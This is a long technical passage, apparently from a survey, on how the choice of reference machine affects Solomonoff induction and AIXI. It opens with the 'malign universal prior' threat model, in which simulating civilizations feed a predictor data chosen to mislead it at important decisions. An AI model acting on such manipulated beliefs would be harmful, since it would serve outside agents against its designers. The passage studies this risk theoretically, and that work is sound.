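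Cohen has a better objection, which is that a program could select important data without any inhabitants. It would search through possible worlds for data on which important decisions depend, and output them unaltered. If the instructions for this search take d bits, the whole program has d + L − k bits. It enjoys the same saving k as the simulation program but predicts no interference, so the comparison that matters is between c and d. Cohen gave these estimates, with ranges in which he thought he had an even chance of ending up after an hour's thought:

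| Requirement | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent inhabitants emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not begun before they can control it | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to mislead the agent later | 5 | 1–12 |
| *Alternative:* a program selects important data directly | 30 | 18–100 |

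The first five estimates add up to 96 bits, which puts the direct program ahead by 66. Cohen later reduced the third estimate to 25, which cuts the lead to 51. Christiano expects the opposite result. He thinks an important decision is hard to define briefly, and that the inhabitants could always create some pattern that is easier to search for. The fourth and fifth estimates together imply that only one civilization in a million tries to mislead anyone, which he finds surprisingly low.

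Nobody has written either program, and Cohen's ranges don't show which is shorter. The low ends of the first five ranges add up to 47 bits, well below the high end of the alternative, although he expects his errors to be correlated. A different reference machine could easily change the difference in length by more than the 51 bits in dispute.

### The cost of simulating and the motive for doing so

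The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). No program can compute a universal prior, so a civilization in a computable universe could influence that prior but couldn't understand its users by simulating them. It could simulate and understand agents that use a practical approximation. But such agents would want answers quickly, so their priors would favor fast programs over slow ones that simulate whole universes, and the civilization couldn't influence those priors.

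A commenter answers that influence doesn't require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without creating a copy of the government. AIXI's division between agent and environment also makes the task easier. The inhabitants need to simulate only the workshop, because the robot's commands reach them through the write-in. They can take as long as they like, since AIXI ignores how long its programs run. But they would still have to rely on approximate reasoning to find out which workshops contain an AIXI and what it would do for a reward.

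Cohen suspects that most civilizations that tried to control their output would do so to survive. If they believed that someone was running their universe because its output matched some real data, they would want the match to continue. He assigns five bits to the decision to mislead, which means that only one in 32 such civilizations would try to mislead. Christiano points out that an attempt may reduce a civilization's weight only slightly. A civilization that commits to trying with a probability of 1 per cent loses only about seven bits. If its hypothesis is 1,000 times as probable as the ordinary one, even halving its weight reduces its share only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent.

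According to Wyeth, intelligent life must also arise early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. It needs a lot of computing power, and it has to care about what happens in other universes, though he suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. It may also have to coordinate with civilizations that have different goals. Xu suggests that 100 rival civilizations could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, so their efforts would rarely cancel out.

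Each requirement adds to c. A requirement that one in a thousand civilizations meets adds ten bits, so five independent requirements of this kind would cancel the 50-bit advantage in the table. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

### How far experience corrects the belief

If the robot's data really come from its workshop, each expected interference that doesn't occur is evidence against the simulation hypothesis. One commenter on Wyeth's post is reassured by the limit on a universal predictor's total error. Another replies that a malign program can stay well within that limit, because it predicts correctly nearly all the time and can select when to make errors.

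If the odds are 2⁵⁰ to 1 against the ordinary program, the robot's future predictions can lose at most about 50 bits in total compared with that program's. The robot loses about 6.6 bits each time it is 99 per cent sure of something false, so it can make at most seven such mistakes. But even one could do harm. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of people who use a predictor to learn what someone in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. If they act on the prediction immediately, the evidence that could correct it arrives a year too late.

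Wyeth argues that the danger fades because the agent comes to expect interference less and less often. A program that interferes at a particular step has to specify that step, and only a limited number of steps have short descriptions. The decline is slow, though, and the expectation could return around important decisions for many years.

Dai objects that the inhabitants could run a trillion simulations of the robot's world at once. After interfering in some of them, they could restart those from an untouched copy, so the combined weight would never fall. Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. As with the Boltzmann brains, longer pointers cancel the gain from more copies.

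The robot can test a promise more easily than a threat. If it installs X because it expects a reward of 1, but receives only 0.5, it has evidence that its data don't come from the inhabitants, though it may be too late to remove X. But if the inhabitants reward X exactly as the real workshop does, and differ only in ending all rewards after Y, the robot installs X and everything that follows fits both hypotheses. Wyeth notes that a threat can stay credible for longer because it may concern only actions that the agent never takes. Experience is then no more likely to correct the robot's belief about the simulation than its belief about its left arm on the dogmatic machine.

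In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior, because any predictor that believes most agents in its position are in simulations may reach the same conclusion. He proposes weighing each possibility by its stakes as well as its probability. If the workshop is real, the choice between X and Y affects a whole factory, but in a simulation that takes little compute, it affects very little. AIXI can't use this remedy, because it values a reward of 1 equally whether it comes from the workshop or from the inhabitants of another universe.

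## Attempts to find a natural machine

Christiano's argument concerned the machines that people would choose without already knowing which world they are in. The usual defense against the scrambling and dogmatic machines is likewise that nobody would choose them. Both claims need an account of which machines are natural. Müller tried to derive such an account from the machines themselves in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (written in 2006, published in 2010).

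### A random walk through the universal machines

Müller compares how likely two machines are to produce s, a string of a million coin flips, from a random program. U_nice is an ordinary universal machine. It almost certainly has no short program for s, so it produces s with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). U_bad prints s if its program begins with 0, and runs the rest of the program on U_nice if it begins with 1. U_bad is also universal, but it produces s with a probability of at least one half.

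His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. U_bad needs one extra bit to run a program written for U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million extra bits to run one written for U_bad, because it has to be given all of s.

To turn this into a ranking, Müller treats a machine that has read part of its program as a new machine. After reading a 1, for example, U_bad behaves exactly like U_nice. In general, machine C emulates machine D through the string x if

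C(xy) = D(y) for every string y.

When a universal machine reads one more bit, it becomes one of two machines, at least one of which is also universal. This defines a random walk from each universal machine to one of its universal successors, chosen with equal probability if there are two. The walk should often visit machines that many others can easily emulate.

Suppose for illustration that there were only two machines, and that the walk moved from the odd one to the natural one with probability 1/2, but back with probability 1/1,024. In the long run it must make both moves equally often, so it would spend 512 times as long on the natural machine. Such long-run shares form a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities μ that another step of the walk leaves unchanged:

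μ(U) = Σ μ(V) · P(V → U), summed over all universal machines V.

If the walk through all universal machines had such a distribution μ, one could average the machines' priors with μ as weights, and the result would not depend on the choice of machine.

### Why the walk never settles

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. He constructs a sequence of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which Mᵢ first reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine U. Otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. Each Mᵢ is universal because it can run any program for U that is preceded by i zeros.

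The walk moves from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ with probability 1 − 2^(−i). Starting at M₁, the chance that it continues along the sequence forever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29.

The machines in the sequence are all different, so in these cases the walk never returns to M₁. Every universal machine can emulate M₁, so the walk can enter the sequence from anywhere, and it eventually stops returning to any given machine. Every machine, including U_nice and U_bad, therefore has a long-run share of zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because each machine in the sequence mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

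These machines are also increasingly biased, printing only ones as long as no block is all zeros. On M₁₀, only about one random program in 512 ever reaches U. The walk can therefore drift forever towards machines that resemble the dogmatic one, although Müller designed it to make such machines rare.

### Renaming the outputs

A second proof explains the failure better. Let σ be a computable rule that renames output strings one for one, such as by swapping 0s and 1s. For any machine U, let σU be the machine that runs like U but applies σ to the output. If U emulates V through x, then σU emulates σV through the same x. Replacing every U with σU therefore leaves the network of machines looking the same, so a stationary distribution would have to give U and σU equal probabilities. The same would hold for the strings s and σ(s). But renamings can turn s into infinitely many other strings, and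 infinitely many equal, positive probabilities cannot add up to one.

Müller gives this a physical interpretation. To measure the complexity of the state of a gas in a box, a physicist first has to write the state down as a string. She could list particle positions before or after velocities, and could use various number formats. Any two encodings differ by a computable renaming, and nothing in the gas makes one correct. Müller concludes that there is "no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence", by his method or any similar one.

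His theorems cover only the random walk, so he argues for the wider conclusion without proving it. The argument is convincing against any ranking based solely on how machines emulate one another, because a renaming leaves all those relations unchanged. Someone could still prefer an encoding for another reason, such as its match with how a robot's sensors work. But this would rely on knowledge of the robot's body, which the machine was supposed to help the robot acquire.

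Treating names equally would also help less than one might hope. Müller's machines receive no actions, but suppose we extend the symmetry to commands. A prior might then give a probability of 0.4 that only using the left arm causes ruin, 0.4 that only using the right arm does, and 0.2 that neither does. If the designers make the robot use its right arm first and nothing bad happens, the probability that using the left arm causes ruin rises to 0.4/0.6, or about 67 per cent. A robot that earns 0.5 with its right arm and hopes to earn 1 with its left would then not use the left.

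Symmetry would help more with beliefs about location. If exchanging "surge" and "no surge" on the meter at noon leaves the prior unchanged, both readings are equally likely beforehand. The robot then unplugs, even if some machine has a shortcut to workshop A. But if the meter distinguishes three sizes of surge, treating all four readings alike makes a surge 75 per cent likely. The probability depends on how the designers encode the readings, though here the robot unplugs at either 50 or 75 per cent.

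### Restricted sets of machines

A smaller set of machines can have a stationary distribution. Müller's example uses a universal machine U and a short string u, and every machine in the set resets itself to U whenever u appears in its program. U must also be able to emulate every machine in the set through strings that do not contain u. If u has ten bits, the next ten coin flips return the walk to U with a probability of at least 1/1,024, wherever the walk is. In the long run, the walk therefore spends at least 1/1,024 of its steps at U.

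The resulting probabilities do not depend on where the walk starts. If the set contains the bitwise inverse of each of its machines, a string and its inverse, such as 10111 and 01000, are equally probable, so individual machines' biases between them disappear. Under further conditions, the probability of a string also equals the weighted average of the frequencies with which the machines output it, which was Müller's original goal.

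But the ranking may still be generous to bad machines. Müller proves that for any two machines C and D in such a set,

2^(−K_C(D)) ≤ μ(D)/μ(C) ≤ 2^(K_D(C)),

where K_C(D) is the length of the shortest string through which C emulates D. If U_nice and U_bad both belonged to the set, this would allow U_bad anything from 2^(−1,000,000) times to twice the probability of U_nice. The dogmatic machine, which runs ordinary programs at a cost of seven bits, could be up to 128 times as probable as the ordinary one. These are only limits, but they do not guarantee that hard-to-emulate machines are rare.

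The set also depends on u and U, which somebody has to choose. Müller shows that no set is uniquely natural, because renaming the outputs of all its machines produces another set with the same properties. A restricted set therefore determines the robot's beliefs about its arm and its workshop, but those beliefs depend on which set the robot's designers chose.

### Short translation programs in both directions

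Under a simpler criterion, a machine is natural if it and some familiar machine have short translation programs for each other. This excludes U_bad, and also the scrambling machine if the robot's lifetime is long. But it requires a familiar machine, so it moves the choice to another machine. Looking for a group of machines that all have short translation programs for one another does not avoid this problem, because Müller's symmetry implies that applying the same renaming to every machine in the group produces another group whose translation programs have exactly the same lengths.

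Suppose we accept a familiar machine U anyway and admit every machine whose two translation programs add up to at most B bits. By the odds limit derived earlier, no admitted machine can change U's odds between two hypotheses by more than a factor of 2^B. Every admitted machine therefore agrees with U on which hypothesis is more likely whenever U favors one by more than B bits. If U favors a harmless left arm over a ruinous one by 20 bits, and B is 15, the robot considers the arm harmless by at least 32 to 1 on every admitted machine. It will then try the arm if it expects that to double its reward. This helps because observation would not have corrected a false belief that the arm is ruinous. But a B of a few dozen bits may already admit a dogmatic machine with a simple policy.

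Beliefs about location are harder to protect. On U, the pointers to workshops A and B have the same length, so neither location starts with an advantage. The robot unplugs if it gives workshop B a probability above 2 per cent, and the criterion guarantees this only if the allowance is at most five bits. In the marking scheme described earlier, each direction needs a header, which takes three bits even with a one-bit index, so the two headers take at least six. A five-bit limit would therefore exclude nearly every machine except U, and probably the languages programmers use as well. Xu's shortest known programs for the Game of Life differ by as much as 720 bits between languages. If these are the shortest possible, a translation program in at least one direction must have 720 bits or more.

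### Averaging over machines

If no single machine is natural, one might average over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that this leaves the class of priors unchanged. Half of the proof is easy, since each machine's prior is a weighted average of environments, and averaging these priors gives another weighted average of environments.

For the other half, take any universal mixture ξ, however bad, and any average c over all the machines. Since c is itself a semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, ξ already gives it some positive weight. Choose a δ (delta) smaller than this weight, remove that much of c from ξ, and rescale the rest:

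ξ′ = (ξ − δc)/(1 − δ), and therefore ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δc.

The mixture ξ′ is still universal, so it corresponds to some machine. The last equation then expresses ξ as an average that gives that machine nearly all the weight and every other machine a little. If ξ is the dogmatic prior, this is an average over all universal machines under which the robot never moves its left arm.

Averaging over machines suggests a way to learn from other robots. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes a method for a collection of separate sequences, such as the documents used to train a language model. After each sequence, the method multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine gave the sequence. It treats the sequences as independent draws from one source, so their order doesn't matter.

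Suppose we extend this to robots and consider just two machines. The ordinary machine gives a harmless left arm a probability of 127/128, and the dogmatic one gives it 1/128. Each record of another robot moving its left arm safely multiplies the odds in favor of the ordinary machine by 127. Even if the dogmatic machine starts ahead by a million to 1, three such records put the ordinary machine ahead by about 2 to 1. A fourth robot, which has never moved its own left arm, then gives the arm a probability of about two-thirds of being harmless. If it earns 0.5 with its right arm and would earn 1 with a harmless left arm, it tries the left.

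Records of where earlier robots turned out to be could correct a bias towards workshop A in the same way. Both corrections depend on the assumption that all the robots are alike and on records of somebody testing the arm or the location. Without such records, the average keeps whatever bias its weights contain. A machine could also make an exception for the fourth robot's serial number, and the weights determine how seriously the robot takes that possibility.

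### Starting with what people already know

Another reply is to accept an arbitrary machine and put existing knowledge in front of the robot's own data. This can work very well for location, because one reliable line giving the robot's street address can distinguish the two workshops before noon, when its percepts cannot. If hypotheses that place the robot at A make that line 2^15 times less probable than those that place it at B, the line cancels the 15-bit shortcut. The simulation hypothesis is harder to correct, because a simulation would copy the address along with everything else.

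As the example of the dogmatic machine shows, only a history that includes a command to the left arm would help correct the agent's beliefs about that arm. Even that history would not rule out a delayed threat.

How the robot receives the knowledge also matters. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) compares a predictor that has the earlier data as its history with one that can only look them up. As the first predictor's history of zeros grows, the probability it gives to a 1 tends to zero. The second begins a new sequence each time, so its probability for a 1 stays above some fixed positive number, however many zeros are in its reference data.

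For a robot on the dogmatic machine, a single harmless left-arm command in its own history disproves the original threat, but a million such commands that it can only look up in a database do not. Programs that ignore the database keep their share of the initial weight, and those programs alone make ruin more than 99 per cent likely at the robot's first left-arm command.

### A machine chosen by agreement

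Ebtekar and colleagues also propose a way to deal with the choice of machine, and they begin with an example of why data can never determine it. In the example, a function f maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and we know only that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit, divided equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). Both f(x) = x, which most people would guess, and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19 fit the data, but the first gives f(0) = 0 and the second gives f(0) = 9. Past success with simple functions doesn't tell us which to choose, because extrapolating from past problems to the next one is a problem of the same kind.

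They therefore replace simplicity with accessibility, the length of the shortest instruction the predictor can use to retrieve something. *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command. Formally, a universal machine U has an extra tape q that holds everything its user can look up, including translators for any other languages the user prefers. People can then agree on one simple U by convention and let q vary from person to person.

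The convention would end some disagreements. Two robots with the same U, the same q and the same history have the same beliefs, whereas the beliefs of the two designers' robots in the workshop example differed by a factor of 32,768. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if q contains only zeros after some point, one can build it into another universal machine V, which gives the same predictions without the extra tape. Choosing q is therefore another way of choosing a machine, and q could introduce a shortcut to workshop A without anyone noticing.

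Their main theorem measures a predictor's loss in bits, as the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. Apart from a constant that depends on U, a rival can beat the universal predictor by at most the number of bits of information its code contains about the data beyond what is in q. A further theorem shows that a short program cannot be expected to create much of this information, so nobody can realistically write a predictor that does much better.

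The theorem measures error in lost bits, which is the wrong measure for beliefs about embodiment. A robot that uses the dogmatic machine and never moves its left arm may lose no bits, because its predictions about the right arm match those of an ordinary robot. The robot at workshop B that expects to be at A loses about 15 bits once, at noon. This loss is a small constant by the theorem's standard, but the surge destroys the robot. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't extend to committed choices. If a predictor has to choose 0 or 1 for the next bit, an adversary can make it wrong every time, while at least one of two fixed rules, always choosing 0 or always choosing 1, would be right at least half the time.

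### Whether any prior is universal

Sterkenburg doubts that any of these priors deserves to be called universal. He starts from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used in 1963 to criticize the search for a formal method of induction. Such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method satisfies both conditions. For any computable method, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the method gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the method is, and the method never learns to predict it.

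Every computable prediction method misses some computable pattern. Solomonoff's approach is meant to avoid this limitation by requiring only that a program can approximate the prior's probabilities from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities and is only limit-computable, like the reflective oracle described earlier. Anyone who uses the prediction must decide when to stop refining it. If they decide by a computable rule, the resulting method is computable and has the same limitation. Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method can be universal.

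Solomonoff priors are attractive because they learn every computable pattern in the limit, but this doesn't help in choosing a machine, since the priors from all universal machines do it equally well, including the dogmatic one. Asking designers for an approximation doesn't help either. Sterkenburg notes that any computable method counts as a finite approximation to the prior of some universal machine. Further arguments for one machine, he writes, "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". He recommends thinking directly about which biases a learning method has or should have. For the robot, this would mean stating what its designers assume about its motors and its location. Such assumptions can settle the robot's beliefs about both, correctly if the assumptions are true.

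Solomonoff prediction depends on the choice of machine and is uncomputable. Its defenders usually answer the first objection by appealing to the long run and the second by appealing to approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that they cannot give both answers at once. The appeal to the long run relies on a theorem that two probability measures almost certainly come to agree if they give probability zero to the same events. Neth uses the invariance theorem to show that the Solomonoff priors of any two machines meet this condition.

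Computable approximations need not agree on which events have probability zero. Putnam's construction shows that each of them gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. For example, a predictor that always gives each bit a probability of one half gives probability zero to an endless string of zeros, while one that gives each zero a probability of one gives that string a probability of one. After a million zeros, the two still disagree about the next bit. A theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that when two predictors disagree about which events have probability zero, at least one of them must give positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. One could admit only approximations that agree on these events, but they would then all rule out the same computable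 sequence in advance.

The long-run argument does not apply to the robot's untried left arm, and long-run learning comes too late for the surge at noon. The argument does imply that the robot will eventually understand an actuator it uses all the time, but even this can fail when the robot uses a computable approximation. Suppose the robot sends the same command every second, and a wheel turns left or right according to the sequence that Putnam's construction gives for the robot's own predictor. The robot sees every result but never learns to predict the wheel, while a robot with a different approximation may learn the pattern.

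## Theories that place the agent inside the world's computation

If no universal machine is natural, theorists could try to build a theory that doesn't need one. AIXI needs a reference machine because it stands outside the world and has to infer which program produces its inputs. The anvil argument gave theorists a separate reason to place the agent inside the world. Three proposals do this by making the agent part of the world's computation, but each requires a new choice.

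### Software, interpreter and reality

Descartes believed that mind and body are separate substances that interact in the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2024) compares the universal machine to this gland, because the machine turns software into physical events much as Descartes thought the gland turned thoughts into movements.

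Bennett represents software as f₁, the interpreter that runs it as f₂, and the reality in which the agent pursues its goals as f₃. The outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)), so success depends on f₂(f₁) and not on f₁ alone. For example, a robot's control program might output 1 to turn left and 0 to turn right. On a computer that swaps the two signals, the same program turns the robot the wrong way. Bennett therefore regards any claim about how well software performs by itself as subjective. He calls the separation of software from hardware computational dualism and sees an instance of it in Leike and Hutter's finding that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if the agent and the intelligence measure use the same machine.

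The point about swapped signals is correct, but AIXI's reference machine is not an interpreter of this kind. In Wyeth and Hutter's mixture, the machine runs only the candidate environments, never AIXI itself. If engineers replace the robot's processor with a different model that computes the same policy, the robot behaves exactly as before. If they keep the processor but switch to a policy based on the dogmatic prior, the robot stops using its left arm. A bad prior would therefore mislead an agent even if its hardware were perfect.

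Bennett acknowledges that he uses the three functions informally. They describe AIXItl better, because its universal machine does run the programs that choose the actions. They also fit the irradiated room, where the robot's computer fails to carry out its policy.

### Weakness in place of simplicity

Bennett's alternative rearranges the functions as f₂(f₃(f₁)). The interpreter now stands for the laws of nature, the environment runs on them, and the mind is part of the environment. The theory starts with a set of possible states of the world and treats a fact as the set of states in which it holds. An *abstraction layer*, such as a particular computer, has a vocabulary of facts, and a statement is a combination of these facts that can all hold at once.

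A policy is also a statement, and it restricts the agent to outputs that include it. Its extension is the set of all statements that include it, and its *weakness* is the size of that set. Among the policies that fit the examples so far, Bennett chooses the weakest instead of the simplest, so that the policy is no more specific than necessary.

Suppose the robot's vocabulary has four facts: the right arm moves, the left arm moves, the movement is slow, and the movement is fast. Only one arm moves at a time. In the examples so far, a slow movement of the right arm was correct and a fast movement of the left arm was not. "Use the right arm" and "move slowly" both fit these examples, but only "move slowly" allows the robot to use its left arm.

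Three statements include "right arm": "right arm" alone, "right arm, slow" and "right arm, fast". "Slow" also appears in three statements, so the two policies are equally weak. The table shows the effect of adding one more fact to the vocabulary. The right arm can move upward only if it moves at all, and we assume that only slow movements can be silent.

| Vocabulary | Weakness of "use the right arm" | Weakness of "move slowly" | Left arm allowed? |
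|---|---|---|---|
| Four facts | 3 | 3 | Undecided |
| With "the right arm moves upward" | 6 | 5 | No |
| With "the movement is silent" | 5 | 6 | Yes |

One extra fact thus determines whether the robot may use its left arm. The vocabulary has even more influence here than a one-bit difference in program length has on AIXI. That one-bit difference would only double the odds, whereas Bennett's rule selects the weaker policy outright, however small the difference in weakness.

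Bennett also proposes that the designer choose the vocabulary with the highest *utility*, which is the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. But both of the larger vocabularies have a utility of 6 − 2 = 4, so they tie under this rule. Utility is highest when the vocabulary contains every possible fact, which Bennett concedes no real system can achieve.

The argument for weakness also assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends this assumption by arguing that any other distribution would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But treating tasks equally probably does not favor weak policies. A task consists of a set of inputs and the correct outputs for them, and a policy is correct if it allows exactly those outputs. So for any set of inputs, a given policy is correct for only one set of outputs. "Use the right arm" and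 "move slowly" are correct for equally many tasks, and a much more specific policy is correct for about as many. As on the scrambling machine, treating all possibilities alike gives the agent no reason to prefer one generalization to another. Bennett relies on proofs from an earlier paper, which presumably use a different way of counting tasks.

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) offers some practical evidence for weakness, citing experiments in which weak policies generalized 110 to 500 per cent better than simple ones. Bennett also argues that an unlimited vocabulary has a single fact for each policy, which makes all policies equally simple. On his account, simplicity works in practice because engineers and natural selection have produced vocabularies in which weak policies are short. If so, a good vocabulary already contains knowledge about the world, just as a well-chosen reference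 machine does.

### Bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), clearly separate the computer that runs the agent from the machine that weights the hypotheses. Their agent is a string of bits on one of the tapes that the world uses for its own computation. The designers choose the initial string π₁, which may have at most l bits, and from then on the world computes what the tape contains. If πₜ is its content at step t, the value of a history is

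V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum runs over all possible contents πₜ. The utility u is between 0 and 1, γₜ is the weight of step t, and ρ gives the probability of each content given the earlier ones. The best agent is the initial string with the highest value.

The formula has no separate actions or percepts, and it doesn't assume that the agent will choose well later. Orseau and Ring illustrate it with an agent in the Game of Life. The designers choose the initial state of a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial square may have to detect and avoid them. The same approach corrects AIXI's mistake about the irradiated room if ρ includes the effect of radiation on the robot's memory.

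The best initial program then depends on ρ, which Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of as a universal mixture biased by everything people know about the world. They also allow ρ to be an accurate model of the real world, though they consider this less realistic, and they admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". A universal mixture again requires a reference machine. By the mixing lemma, ρ can give a probability of 0.99 to a world that erases the robot's tape forever once a command to the left arm appears on it. If an erased tape has no utility and the right arm earns 0.5 per step, the best initial program never sends that command. The program need not contain any belief about the left arm, because the designers' prior already rules out using it.

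Embedding also gives the reference machine a new kind of influence, because a world that contains the agent's code can respond to the code itself. In AIXI's hypotheses, two programs that send the same commands get the same results. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. If the machine assigns this environment a weight of 0.999, the agent's expected reward is at most 0.001 per step, however it behaves.

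Wyeth and Hutter think this framework captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. The formula ranks strings of bits by their consequences, so it would rank a fixed list of commands by the same standard as a program that learns. It is also unclear where to look for the agent's beliefs about its embodiment, since ρ gives predictions for the robot but the best program may make none. Orseau and Ring observe that the boundary between agent and world may disappear soon after the first step. They value the framework partly because it lets people discuss where that boundary lies and what it means for an agent to die.

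### Which programs the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, keep the agent's beliefs but remove the read-out and write-in from its hypotheses. They object that these parts, which they call bridge rules, give the agent's camera a special status. Because "every pixel is black" is a short description of a percept, a hypothesis needs few extra bits to specify a world whose laws change when someone throws a towel over the camera. Describing the same event in terms of atoms is very complicated, so a theory about the physical world should give such an exception almost no weight.

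A physicalist hypothesis consists of a set of possible physical states and a joint belief about those states and the outputs of programs. These programs include the agent's own, run on each possible history. The agent exists wherever the universe runs that program, so the hypothesis doesn't need a pointer to the agent.

An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the state of the universe depends on the program's output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. The universe computes this product if someone works it out or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. If the universe would look the same whatever the answer was, it does not compute the product.

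Suppose there is only one program, and it moves the robot's left arm if its output is 1. The transform then works as follows:

1. List the pairs of output and physical state that the hypothesis allows. If the motor works, these are (0, still) and (1, moved).
2. Attach to each pair a set of outputs that the physical state might leave open, including the pair's own output.
3. Replace the pair's output with each of the others in the set. If the hypothesis doesn't allow the resulting pair, reject the set.

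For (1, moved), the set {0, 1} fails because the hypothesis doesn't allow (0, moved). Only {1} remains, so the state reveals the output and the universe runs the program. If the motor is disconnected, the allowed pairs are (0, still) and (1, still). The set {0, 1} then passes, and the universe may not be running the program.

Chance makes this a matter of degree. Suppose the arm moves with probability 0.8 if the output is 1 and, because of vibrations, with probability 0.1 if it is 0. The two distributions share a probability of 0.1 for "moved" and 0.2 for "still", a total overlap of 0.3, so the transform gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the universe is not running the program.

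This works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to the possible outputs. Kosoy explains in a comment that with ordinary probabilities, nearly every program would count as running. For example, if an agent is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, the answer is the same in every state it considers possible, so every state appears to reveal the answer.

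The bridge transform also treats opposite wirings differently than AIXI does. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. In one, the arm moves only if the output is 1, and in the other, only if it is 0. Averaging their predictions gives the arm an even chance of moving whatever the output is, which is how the scrambling machine made AIXI indifferent. Kosoy and Appel instead apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and then average the results. The universe runs the agent's program under both hypotheses, so the agent is certain that its output makes a difference, though it doesn't know which output moves the arm.

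### Copies and the value of existing

In the two-workshop example, this theory removes the reference machine's influence because a single world contains both workshops and runs the robot's program in both. Workshops A and B are then no longer competing hypotheses about where the robot is, so a shortcut to A changes nothing.

But the robot still has to decide whether to unplug before noon. Kosoy and Appel describe agents in terms of losses instead of rewards, and suggest that a selfish agent's loss should be that of its best-off copy. If both copies stay plugged in, the surge destroys the one at B, but the one at A loses nothing. If they unplug, each loses 0.01. The robot therefore stays plugged in, whatever the reference machine. A different loss function could reverse this choice. An agent that adds up the rewards of all its histories would prefer to unplug, because the copies' meters then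 show different readings and the universe runs two histories instead of one. Kosoy and Appel call their own definition "somewhat arbitrary", so the designers now have to choose a loss function instead of a pointer.

The theory does limit this choice. The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program but cannot rule this out, because a closer look at the physical details might reveal the program. The agent also prepares for the worst case its hypothesis allows, so if it considered some computation harmful, it would always act as if the universe ran it. The result is the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never make things worse.

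Kosoy illustrates this with an agent whose only possible experiences are a red room and a green room. Experiencing neither must be the worst outcome, experiencing both must be the best, and experiencing only one falls in between. For a selfish agent, death is therefore always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. AIXI, by contrast, prefers death if all its rewards are negative. Kosoy and Appel find the principle odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists or that something may be wrong with the formalism. They also consider accepting the consequences.

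*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The original transform allows for any program to be running. The "conservative" version starts from only those possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis permits. For the disconnected motor, this version implies that the universe isn't running the program. The change also lets an agent consider some computations worse than none.

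This change has a drawback. Suppose a more detailed description of the robot shows that a small lamp lights up whenever the output is 1. The original transform left open the possibility that the program was running, so the new detail only narrows down its result. But the conservative transform ruled this possibility out, so the new detail reverses its result. Kosoy and Appel had anticipated this problem when they considered a similar change, and they expected such a change to harm the agent's ability to learn.

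### The language of physical laws

A physicalist agent also needs a prior over its hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel recommend one that favors simple hypotheses, but simplicity again depends on the language used to describe them. They list finding a natural version of Solomonoff's prior for physicalist hypotheses as an open problem.

Their theory makes some prejudices harder to introduce by accident. Suppose the robot's control program takes 1,000 bits. AIXI can express "commands to the left arm bring ruin" in a few dozen bits, because the command is one of its basic terms. A physicalist hypothesis has to specify the program or the arm within the physical world, which could take around 1,000 bits more than the ordinary laws alone. The robot would then give the threat very little weight.

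A universal machine with the control program built in could express the threat in seven bits, but an ordinary machine would need about 1,000 bits to describe that machine. A rule that limits translation programs to a few dozen bits in each direction would therefore exclude the machine with the built-in program, although it would admit AIXI's dogmatic machine. This protection depends on the agent's code not being built into the language. Kosoy and Appel consider measuring description length relative to that code, so that physicalist and Cartesian hypotheses become about equally likely. The threat would then have a short description again.

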